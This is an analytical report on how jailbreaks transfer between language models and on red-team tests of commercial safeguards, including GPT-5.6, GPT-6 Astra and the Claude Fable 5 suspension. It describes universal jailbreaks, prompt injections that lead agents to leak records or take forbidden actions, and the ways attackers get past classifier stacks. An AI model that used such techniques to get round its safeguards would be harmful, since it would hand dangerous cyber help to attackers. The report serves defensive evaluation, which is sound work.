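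Models in one family come from the same developer, which probably reused much of its safety data, so the correlation with similarity on harmless prompts may partly reflect shared gaps in that data. Both explanations could be true. A gap in the safety examples might let a jailbreak through, and similar representations might determine whether the same prompt reaches the same gap in another model.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* helps to separate these possibilities because its researchers gave every model the same safety training. They started from 75 base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. These came from three separate training runs on each of 25 collections of data. The researchers then made two safety-trained models from each base model, changing only the order of the safety training examples. They ran each of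 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on each of the resulting 150 models and recorded how often the prompt got past the model's refusals.

| What two models had in common, besides the safety training | Correlation between their weaknesses | Reliable jailbreaks that carried over |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but separate training runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the data nor the training run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

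A correlation of 1 would mean that each prompt worked equally often on both models, apart from chance variation. A jailbreak is "reliable" if it worked on a model at least nine times in ten.

The same safety data, with the same gaps, therefore produced noticeably different weaknesses when the base model came from another run. Repeating a run with the same starting numbers and data order made the weaknesses only slightly more similar. Such repeats correlated at 0.844, much closer to the correlation for separate runs than to that for models with a common base. Of 91 attack templates, the most successful against one model was also the most successful against the other in 67 per cent of pairs with the same base model, but in only 27 per cent of pairs from separate runs on the same data.

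Still, a correlation of 0.779 between models with different data and different runs is high. Some jailbreaks are strong against almost any model, and almost all models refuse certain requests, so any two lists of weaknesses will agree to some extent. When the researchers subtracted both effects on a subset of prompts, the difference between pairs with a common base model and pairs with only common data grew from 0.210 to 0.525. It is harder to say how much the shared safety training contributed to the remaining agreement. When the researchers replaced the safety data for three base models, sharing a base model mattered about as much as before, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safety data.

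The choice of data affected how often a model failed more than it affected which jailbreaks worked on it. By a rough estimate, it accounted for about half of the variation in overall failure rates.

If a developer makes a new version by redoing only the safety training on an existing base model, with similar examples, most of the old weaknesses would probably remain. Building a new base model would remove some of them and introduce others. The models tested had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, so the size of the effect may be different in commercial models.

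Two studies of model activations suggest what a shared weakness could be. In many models, a pattern in the activations called the refusal direction is associated with refusal. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 attack strings on each of four open-weight models. Transfer correlated with how strongly a string moved the activations away from the refusal direction, and only weakly with how similar two requests were in meaning. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that a correction derived from one class of jailbreaks also made quite different classes less effective. Different jailbreaks may therefore rely on a common mechanism, in which case a fix for one could protect against others.

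### Transfer between developers and versions

The largest public test of transfer between developers used AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a four-week competition in March and April 2025 whose sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

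Most of the rules had little to do with cyberattacks. Participants tried to make agents leak private records, take forbidden actions or produce prohibited content, including malicious code. Many of the attacks were prompt injections, which hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. The attacker may then be a third party deceiving the user's agent, unlike in cyber misuse, where the user is the attacker.

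The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single attempt produced a violation for 20 to 60 per cent of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts raised this to nearly 100 per cent for most models. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the competition, and they were vulnerable as well.

The organisers tried attacks made for one model on the others and found that models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses, as with Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on weaker ones. Ball and colleagues saw the same asymmetry between two open-weight models. One widely applicable attack caused violations in 45 to 58 per cent of the behaviours on three Gemini models, and in 33 per cent on models from Meta and Cohere.

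These figures are for unusually good attacks. The organisers kept only attacks that passed a stricter check, up to five for each combination of model and behaviour. Most attacks in the competition were closely tailored to one such combination. The results show that people can find broadly effective attacks in a few weeks, but not that a typical jailbreak transfers.

*JailBound* (2026) measured how often jailbreaks made on one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B, worked on other models, including the newer Qwen3.5 series.

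| Models attacked | Number of models | Range of success rates | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other Qwen2.5 models | 5 | 36–57% | 44% |
| Newer Qwen3.5 models | 5 | 38–61% | 51% |
| Google's Gemma 3 | 4 | 32–44% | 38% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 4 | 24–50% | 35% |

The jailbreaks worked best within the Qwen family, which fits the findings on similarity, but they also often worked on other developers' models. Surprisingly, they were no less successful on the newer Qwen series than on models of the same generation. Closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest success rates, with Google's Gemini models in between. The low rates may come from better refusals, classifiers around the models, or a lack of similarity to Qwen.

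By contrast, *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama and eight GPT models and found that newer models were harder to jailbreak than older ones in the same family. One plausible reason the results differ is that *JailMeter* used established methods, which developers could have trained newer models against. Qwen3.5's developers could hardly have trained on the jailbreaks in *JailBound*, because the researchers generated those themselves. Model size may also have played a part. *JailMeter* reported that small models sometimes resist because they can't follow a complicated jailbreak, and the Qwen3.5 models in *JailBound* were larger on average than the Qwen2.5 ones.

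Transfer rates also vary a good deal with the method. The survey *SoK* tested attacks across models, and the most transferable one succeeded about 43 per cent of the time on average. A rate measured on one set of prompts is a poor guide to the rate on another, so no single number describes how well jailbreaks transfer.

A closed model's behaviour can still give some warning of how often jailbreaks will succeed against it. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) compared 82 models from 24 providers by the similarity of their answers. For most categories of request, the models that behaved most like a given model predicted its jailbreak rate better than other models from the same provider did. Answers to harmless questions also helped predict the rate, in line with Angell and colleagues' finding about harmless prompts.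 But these predictions cover only how often a model fails, and two models with the same failure rate can fail on different jailbreaks.

Defenders can also use transfer. Cai and colleagues built a safeguard that first gives a prompt to small models and has a classifier check their draft answers before the large model starts responding. If a jailbreak also affects the small models, the classifier can detect it from their drafts. This reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4 per cent compared with a classifier given only the prompt, although the reduction varied widely.

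### From a model alone to a deployed system

Most of these experiments attacked models without the classifiers used in deployed products. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured how much ability five Claude models kept under 28 jailbreaks, and reported that most of the 28 do not defeat current production classifiers. Timm and colleagues likewise found no universal jailbreak on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaks that transfer between unprotected models 40 or 50 per cent of the time may therefore transfer far less often between deployed products.

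How far it falls depends partly on whether two products' classifiers miss the same things. OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model because the models' activations differ, but it does not present this difference as a barrier to transfer. A jailbreak that escapes Sol's classifier might fail against Terra's because the two were trained separately, but classifiers trained on similar examples with similar methods could still miss similar jailbreaks.

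Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, provide some theory that bears on this. They distinguish attacks on a model's input, such as text, from attacks that alter its internal activations directly. Suppose a model turns an input *x* into activations *φ*(*x*), and a fixed set of weights *w* turns those into a score, *w*·*φ*(*x*). A second model computes the same scores, but its activations are a rotated version of the first model's, *Rφ*(*x*), and its weights are rotated to match, *Rw*. For any input, the two scores are equal:

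(*Rw*)·(*Rφ*(*x*)) = *w*·*φ*(*x*)

An input that fools the first model therefore fools the second. But if an attacker adds a change *d* directly to the activations, the first score shifts by *w*·*d* and the second by (*Rw*)·*d*, which is usually quite different. With a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the change that works best on the first model has on average only about 1.2 per cent as much effect on the second. It is also as likely to lower the second model's score as to raise it. In experiments on language models, Gupta and colleagues found that attacks on internal activations mostly failed to transfer, except between models with closely aligned representations.

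This is weaker support than it first appears for the idea that separate activation classifiers limit transfer, because users of a hosted model can only send inputs and can't edit its activations. A linear probe also has the form *w*·*φ*(*x*). If Terra's activations were a rotated version of Sol's, a new probe trained on Terra could learn the rotated weights and give every prompt the same score as before, including the prompts that Sol's probe missed. OpenAI has to fit new weights because the activations differ, but that difference alone doesn't imply that the two probes would miss different prompts. Real models are not exact rotations of one another, though, so the probes would probably judge some texts differently.

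*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) is a closer test of separate classifiers. It describes image attacks on four guard models, which are classifiers that screen content for other AI systems. Images altered to fool one guard model succeeded 75.6 to 85.9 per cent of the time on that model, but 0.7 to 3.7 per cent of the time on the others. The researchers attribute the drop to the guard models' different image-processing components. This is the clearest evidence that an attack on one classifier can fail on another that was built separately, but its relevance to text jailbreaks is doubtful. The attacks caused false alarms rather than letting harmful requests through. They also exploited fine details of how each system encodes images, and Gupta and colleagues found that text attacks transfer between models where image attacks often fail.

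Another study of images suggests the opposite. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that clean up an image before a classifier sees it. Images prepared against one such defence defeated others of the same general type 80.4 per cent of the time on average. The defences had the same goal and shared weaknesses, though their designs differed. The study excludes systems that detect and reject suspicious inputs, which Wang and colleagues don't expect to behave in the same way. A safety classifier is such a detector, so the study only weakly supports the idea that similar methods produce similar weaknesses.

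The experiments on language models are more relevant, even though they measured refusals. Among models with the same data and safety training, separate pretraining runs reduced the transfer of reliable jailbreaks by about a fifth. If classifiers behave similarly, fitting a new one for each model would stop some old jailbreaks, but many others would still work because the classifiers share data and methods. This is an argument by analogy, since none of these experiments tested text jailbreaks against activation classifiers trained for two different models. On the evidence so far, partial transfer is more likely than attackers having to start over with each separately trained classifier.

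Sol, Terra and Luna share much of OpenAI's monitor. All three use the same topic classifier, which OpenAI updated from the one it used with GPT-5.5 and earlier models. A flag from either this classifier or an activation classifier sends a conversation to the safety reasoner, so the activation classifiers can only add to what the topic classifier catches. The three models also share the safety reasoner. If it wrongly classifies a harmful answer as safe, that answer could get through on any of them, but OpenAI can also protect all three with one fix.

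## Red-team tests before and after a repair

Red-team tests before a launch include the classifiers around a deployed product, which most experiments on transfer leave out. Developers let experts attack all the safeguards together, fix the weaknesses they find, and often let them attack again. The results show whether a repair stops only the reported jailbreak or also makes the next one harder to find.

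Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its work with OpenAI. In 2025 the two worked on safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI, AISI attacked prototype systems, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again, with meetings about once a week from May until the release of GPT-5 in August. They used a similar cycle for cyber safeguards in 2026.

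### GPT-5.5 and a repair that nobody outside could check

OpenAI gave AISI a set of malicious cyber requests to try on the protected version of GPT-5.5, which was released in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), AISI's experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak, which obtained prohibited content on every request in the set. The jailbreak also worked over many turns while the model was using software tools, which is how an attacker would want to use the model.

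OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI would normally have attacked the final version, but the version it received had a configuration fault, so it could not verify that the changes worked. Nothing indicates that the repair failed, but the only assurance that it worked comes from OpenAI.

The fault also shows that testers can only judge the combination of models, policies and settings they are given. If the product differs from that combination in one setting, a good test result may not apply to the product.

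Other outside experts attacked GPT-5.5 in separate campaigns and had more opportunity to see the effects of repairs. They used requests chosen to test the boundary of OpenAI's policy on severe cyber misuse, including in long tasks. Strategies they had already used worked less well against later configurations, and the launch configuration blocked every verified, high-severity cyber jailbreak from these campaigns. That result excludes any jailbreak that OpenAI could not confirm or considered less serious. Still, the campaigns are reasonable evidence that OpenAI can block particular jailbreaks once it knows about them.

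GPT-5.5's classifiers did better in biology than in cyber. Experts who kept trying could get past the model's own refusals, but the safety reasoner, the slower of OpenAI's two monitors, caught the most important of these jailbreaks even before the final configuration. Different people ran the biology and cyber tests, so the difference in results may partly reflect differences between the testers. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that safeguards that work in biology will also work for cyber requests.

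### GPT-5.6 and a universal jailbreak in every round

AISI tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds before its release in July, and in each round OpenAI improved the system in response to the jailbreaks AISI reported. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks to find flaws and develop exploits. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact on public tests of offensive cyber skill.

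By launch, OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks on AISI's list. AISI had found new jailbreaks each time it looked, and it still expected more.

Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June. They too focused on universal jailbreaks. If a jailbreak first produced prohibited output on several examples, OpenAI then tried it on longer tasks. OpenAI says it mitigated all of the organisations' findings before launch.

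These results don't make clear whether the safeguards had become stronger since GPT-5.5. OpenAI estimated that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models. Yet AISI needed six hours to get past the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and often only "hours" on GPT-5.6. The additional blocking may have mostly affected ordinary requests near the boundary and done little against a determined expert. Or the testers' better information may have offset a real improvement, since OpenAI gave them more access to the safeguards' internals than in any earlier round of testing.

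FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-July, which is consistent with AISI's findings. FAR.AI relied mostly on public techniques, whereas AISI's experts could study why an attempt had failed and use that to design the next one. OpenAI had also worked on blocking AISI's jailbreaks by the time FAR.AI began. The two tests suggest that someone using widely known methods would probably have failed against Sol, while a skilled team developing its own might have succeeded.

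### What OpenAI's automated search measured

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using several methods and more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours. That is about a month of work for a thousand A100s, which are Nvidia AI chips.

The company then tried the best universal jailbreak from the search on CyberGym's long tasks, in which a model must reproduce known flaws in real software.

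| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks solved | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% | The model's normal ability |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% | Ability that remains under the jailbreak |
| Jailbreak, with the first safeguards on | 10.0% | Ability an attacker could actually use |
| Jailbreak, after further repairs | 0% | Whether this attack still worked |

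The first two figures differ by only 0.6 percentage points, so the jailbreak hardly affected the model's competence, and the classifiers had to provide nearly all the protection.

With the first safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0 per cent of the tasks instead of 83.0 per cent, a reduction of about seven-eighths. That may not be enough against an attacker who can choose from a long list of flaws and needs only one working result. Such an attacker can keep trying after many failures, at least until the developer notices the pattern and closes the account.

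The fall from 10.0 per cent to zero measures the effect of the repair. OpenAI says the attack informed its work on making the safeguards more robust, and it then tested the improved system with the same attack. This check is sensible, because a repair should at least stop the attack it was made for, but it is also the easiest test for a repair to pass. The figure of more than 99 per cent for Fable 5's retrained classifier comes from the same kind of test.

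Even for the attack that OpenAI tested, zero successes don't prove that the true success rate is zero. A common statistical rule of thumb is that if an event never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. So 300 tasks without a success would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1 per cent. The uncertainty about other attacks is much larger.

### Why zero for one attack is compatible with AISI's findings

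OpenAI's 0 per cent is the success rate of one jailbreak after OpenAI had repaired the system against it. AISI, which succeeded in every round, was free to look for any jailbreak that still worked. A repair that blocks one jailbreak may still leave the system vulnerable to others.

A simple model shows how much difference a repair can make to someone who is looking for another way in. Suppose that *N* universal jailbreaks are within reach of an expert team, that all are equally easy to find, and that the team searches at a steady pace. The average time to the next discovery is then some constant *k* divided by *N*. If a repair removes *m* of the jailbreaks, the average time becomes

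*k* / (*N* − *m*),

which is *N* / (*N* − *m*) times as long as before.

How much a repair lengthens the search for a jailbreak depends on what share of the jailbreaks it removes. If a search used to take six hours and a repair removed five of 50 jailbreaks, the search would then take about six hours and forty minutes. If the repair removed five of only six, it would take 36 hours. This calculation treats all jailbreaks as equally easy to find. In practice, red-teamers tend to find the easy ones first, so repairs should raise the time somewhat faster than the calculation suggests.

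AISI's results look more like the first case. If the early repairs had removed most of the universal jailbreaks AISI could find, later rounds should have taken much longer or found nothing. The hours AISI needed in each round would be the best evidence, but OpenAI says only that the jailbreaks often took hours. The last round may have taken considerably longer than the first, with each repair making jailbreaks harder to find.

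A repair may also block a whole family of jailbreaks if the developer retrains a classifier on the reported jailbreak and many variations of it. In the model, this means a larger *m*. Evidence from model activations that different jailbreaks can share a mechanism gives some hope of this. AISI expected "similar jailbreaks" to surface for GPT-5.6, which suggests that the repairs had not covered the whole family, though this was a forecast and not a test of the final system.

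The automated search returns the best attack its methods can reach, so if it finds only weak attacks, the safeguards may be strong or the methods may be weak. OpenAI's best automated attack got past the safeguards on a tenth of the CyberGym tasks. OpenAI does not give a comparable figure for AISI's jailbreaks, but those supported long tasks and seemed to preserve the model's ability, so human experts may well have found attacks at least as good as any from the search. The two efforts probably complement each other, because automation can try far more variations than a person could, and human experts can notice weaknesses that no one thought to include in the search.

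### What testers know that attackers do not

An obvious objection to AISI's results is that its testers had information ordinary users don't get. OpenAI let them read the safety reasoner's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out its answer. They also had the exact wording of the policy and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. The private testers of GPT-5.6 received much of the same information. An ordinary user sees only that an answer has stopped or that the model has declined, and has to guess why.

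This is a serious objection to treating AISI's times as estimates of how long a criminal would need. Someone who knows which part of a stack caught an attempt can work on that part alone. OpenAI thinks the access let testers examine likely weak points far more systematically than ordinary product access would have. An attacker who makes many failed attempts also risks an account review, and has to start again with a new account if OpenAI closes the old one.

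On the other side, AISI has a small team and a limited period before each launch. Attackers can keep trying for as long as the product is on sale, and there can be many of them. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of finding a universal jailbreak, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 200 people each had an independent 1 per cent chance of finding a jailbreak, there would be about an 87 per cent chance that at least one of them would find one. Only one has to succeed if that person publishes the result. Assuming independence overstates the attackers' chances, since many would try the same familiar ideas, but even 50 people with really different approaches would have a 39 per cent chance.

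Most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot are less skilled than AISI's staff, and many of the best are paid to report what they find. The number of people trying therefore matters less than the number of skilled people who would rather use or publish a jailbreak than report it. Nobody has a good estimate of the second number, and it is likely to rise when a model can do more valuable things.

These considerations point to opposite conclusions, and the published results don't show which is stronger. To measure how much the inside information helps, a developer could give it to one expert team and have an equally skilled team attack the same system as ordinary customers. Without such a comparison, AISI's hours are best read as a measure of how many weaknesses remain for an expert who is told where to look. That measure is also more useful to a developer deciding what to repair, because it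 doesn't depend on attackers not knowing the policy.

Several of the private organisations had worked with OpenAI over many launches and knew its policies and safeguards. This experience saves time and probably makes them better at finding variations on earlier attacks, but it could also lead them to search the same places and miss something a newcomer would find. OpenAI also chooses and pays these testers and reports their results itself, which is a further reason to value AISI as a separate check. OpenAI published AISI's findings even though they were unflattering, which makes them more credible than another statement that all findings had been dealt with.

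### Whether universal jailbreaks are becoming harder to find

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI) contains the clearest reported increase in the effort needed to jailbreak a model. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that the better-protected one took experts about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak, more than seven hours instead of roughly ten minutes. The comparison covered only those two models and concerned biological misuse, not cyberattacks. AISI also stressed that safeguards vary between models and that it had found weaknesses in every system it had tested.

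The 40-fold difference shows that developers can quickly make universal jailbreaks much harder to develop. It doesn't show that all developers have done so, or that improvement will continue at that rate. Developers can also make a classifier for biological weapons strict without disrupting many customers, because few need detailed help in that area. They have less room to block cyber requests because of dual-use security work.

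There is no comparable series for cyber safeguards. AISI's figures of six hours for GPT-5.5 and "often within hours" for GPT-5.6 come from different models, different requests and probably different levels of access. They are of the same order as the seven hours in the biology comparison, but we can infer little from this about which field is better protected. They are shorter than the several days that Anthropic expects Fable 5's cyber classifiers to withstand, although that is another company's system.

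*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, reports more detailed results, again from outside cybersecurity. The classifiers learn from examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and prohibited content. The research applied them to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with most attention to chemistry and biology. In an automated test, jailbreaks succeeded 86 per cent of the time against the model alone and 4.4 per cent of the time with the classifiers added.

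In a public challenge, people then tried to get a version of the system to answer eight prohibited questions. Within about a week, four participants had succeeded on all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The low success rate in the automated test was accurate for the attacks it included, but it did not predict whether the best of several hundred motivated people would get through. OpenAI's 0 per cent likewise covers only the attacks tested and may not predict whether such people would succeed.

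The 2026 version, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, did better against human attackers. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on it, and none of their attacks obtained answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. An attack that obtained such answers to seven questions would still have fallen short. The test questions were also about weapons, whereas Fable 5's cyber classifiers, which share the design, have to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that are much more similar.

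AISI reported in February 2026 that an automated attack could defeat even strong classifiers. The hours of skilled human work needed to find a jailbreak may therefore become a less reliable measure of protection. If automated methods keep improving, developers will also need to report how much computing time a successful attack takes and how often the system is likely to detect the attacker.

### Launch tests of the newest models

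OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, went further than those of GPT-5.6 by including systematic variations of established attacks as well as replays of old jailbreaks. OpenAI used ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model must turn known flaws into working exploits, which is closer to a real attack than reproducing a flaw. Neither the previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor the variations produced a successful exploit.

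The result for variations is more useful than the result for exact copies, because an attacker whose published prompt stops working will try changing it. OpenAI reported shortly before the launch that Astra solved all of ExploitBench without the restrictions, using access meant for vetted defenders. The lack of successful exploits therefore reflects the safeguards and not a lack of ability. However, OpenAI designed the variations itself, and an outsider might change an old attack in ways that its testers did not consider.

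OpenAI's search for new techniques found additional jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and the company added mitigations for them. Its testers could see Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies. One measured part of the search took about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only computation by the model under attack. This figure can't be compared directly with the 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI says its newer attack methods achieve more with the same amount of computing.

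Four private organisations also attacked Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Private testers of GPT-5.6 had produced findings that needed repair, but the two results are not directly comparable because the criteria differed. For GPT-5.6, a jailbreak passed the first screen if it produced prohibited output on several examples. For Astra, OpenAI assessed how much prohibited behaviour a jailbreak unlocked and, where it unlocked some, how much of the model's ability survived. A jailbreak that produced some forbidden answers could therefore fail to qualify. The Astra criteria come closer to measuring danger, but they also make it more likely that testers will find no qualifying jailbreak.

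Astra's refusals have probably improved as well. With the production classifiers off, OpenAI tested the model against automated attackers that could hold a conversation and adapt their approach to its answers. The model passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of a fixed number of attempts. This is a severe standard, because a model that withstood each attempt 95 per cent of the time would withstand 20 independent attempts only about 36 per cent of the time. Astra did better on this measure than earlier OpenAI models. The attackers differed from those used in its training, so the gain is unlikely to come from memorised examples alone.

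Even if universal jailbreaks are rarer on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, each one could be much more useful to an attacker. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model with "critical" cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which was released in the same month. This does not rule out less serious jailbreaks, such as the few that worked in Franco's test. Some of these may unlock only tasks within the safety margin, which Anthropic widened because the model was more capable.

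In November, Anthropic released a newer flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2's cyber safeguards as strong. The September results are a reasonable starting point for judging the new models, but they come from earlier models, and either company may have changed its safeguards since.

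Older safeguards can also remain in use after a new flagship appears. In late September OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with the same safeguards it had described for their GPT-5.6 namesakes. The new models refuse more jailbreak attempts on their own. In the cyber test with fixed prompts, GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8 per cent and GPT-6 Luna 87.5 per cent, compared with 59.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But their monitoring follows the design in which AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, so AISI's expectation that similar ones would appear may also apply to these models.

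## The Claude Fable 5 case and the rating of jailbreak severity

Outsiders reported ways around Claude Fable 5's safeguards after its release, whereas red-teamers who find a jailbreak before a launch report it privately, which gives the developer time to fix it. Three days after the release, the US government restricted access to the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from all customers for nearly three weeks. Most of the argument since then has been about how serious the reported jailbreaks were, and it led Anthropic to propose a scale for rating jailbreak severity.

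### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, when the US government was already worried about what new models could do. The week before, President Trump had signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also posted what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Anthropic denied that any of this amounted to a jailbreak of its safety systems.

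The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. That evening, the programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute, and the script lost access at 9:59 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

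Axios reported, in an article summarised by Willison, that senior Anthropic safety staff were due to meet the Commerce Department on 15 June. Its unnamed sources blamed the shutdown partly on personality clashes. One suggested that if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak, a change of attitude at Anthropic might resolve the dispute. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

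### What prompted the directive

Sources disagree about what triggered the directive. Hall, writing for 0DIN on 16 June, named Pliny's post as the immediate cause. Anthropic says the directive came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also names the Amazon report as the cause.

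The Amazon report is the more likely trigger. On the evening of the directive, Anthropic described a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws, which fits the Amazon report much better than Pliny's mixture of subjects. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic had shown her the White House's report on the jailbreak, and her description also fits the Amazon report. Hall wrote two weeks before Anthropic gave its full account.

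None of these accounts comes from the government. Anthropic said the directive gave no details of the national-security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Pliny's post could still have made officials more worried, and if Axios's sources are right, relations between the two sides also mattered. The suspension is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous either jailbreak was.

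### What the Amazon researchers' method gave an attacker

Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do the same work. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the flaws Fable 5 had found. For the single piece of exploit code, it tested eight models, including the small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce an equivalent. Anthropic concluded that the method had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, and had got past the classifiers only in the safety margin, where they block work that is probably harmless.

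Moussouris defended the model on different grounds. By her account, the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused their direct request before they found another that it would answer, and they needed further manual work to get their final result. In her view, the requests were defensive, and Anthropic couldn't remove the model's ability to answer them without making it worse at everyday security work. She argued that the export controls would therefore harm American defenders. Willison agreed, and worried that officials without technical knowledge might ban any model that can help people secure their code.

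Moussouris's view carries some weight because she read the report and says Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic gave her the report, and she doesn't claim to have repeated the tests on other models. The results for the eight models come from Anthropic alone.

If weaker models can reproduce everything in the report, the report shows no uplift, but the same method might have produced more on harder problems. Flaws that were already public or deliberately planted are not a hard test. A better test would apply the method to tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models mostly can't, such as the Firefox exploits on which Mythos 5 succeeded ten times as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that the method unlocked no such ability, but its account includes no results from this kind of test.

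The case for the government's caution rests on that possibility. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards keep the public from using that ability. The Center for AI Safety argued that if people could easily jailbreak Fable 5, it might pose a national-security risk large enough to prompt intervention in any other industry. On the public evidence, Fable 5 was not easy to jailbreak, since the researchers had a narrow jailbreak at most. But officials had seen one way past a safeguard that was three days old, and they couldn't yet know whether more serious jailbreaks would follow.

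### The repair and its cost

Anthropic worked closely with the government to train an improved classifier to detect the behaviour in the Amazon report. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Someone who can try again may still get an answer. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, a hundred attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one answer. Anthropic responds that the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker.

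The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Their agreement is notable because CAISI is part of the government that had just restricted the model. If the original safeguards were already strong, the suspension is harder to justify on technical grounds. However, this is Anthropic's summary and it gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how long CAISI tested or whether it looked for variants of the reported technique.

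The repair made the model less useful for routine coding and debugging, because the new classifier flags harmless requests more often. The gain in safety is doubtful, since Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code. Someone who repeated the Amazon researchers' requests after the repair might have got much the same help from Opus 4.8. The repair may have reassured officials more than it hindered attackers, although a stricter classifier could also stop a more dangerous use of the same method.

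Anthropic later loosened its restrictions and now lets every user of Fable 5.1 search for flaws in source code. Any customer can therefore probably get some of what the Amazon researchers needed a special method to obtain in June.

### The dispute over what counts as a jailbreak

Pliny and Anthropic disagreed partly about facts. Anthropic examined Pliny's examples and said that Fable 5 had not written some of them and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. It also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous material. Such a review is useful but limited, because a later search might also miss a jailbreak that evaded the classifiers.

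Pliny and Anthropic also meant different things by "jailbreak." Pliny counted getting the model to talk about subjects it would normally refuse to discuss. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack or a biological weapon. The company said that nearly all language models have long been vulnerable to being coaxed past their own refusals, and that this leaves the separate classifiers working.

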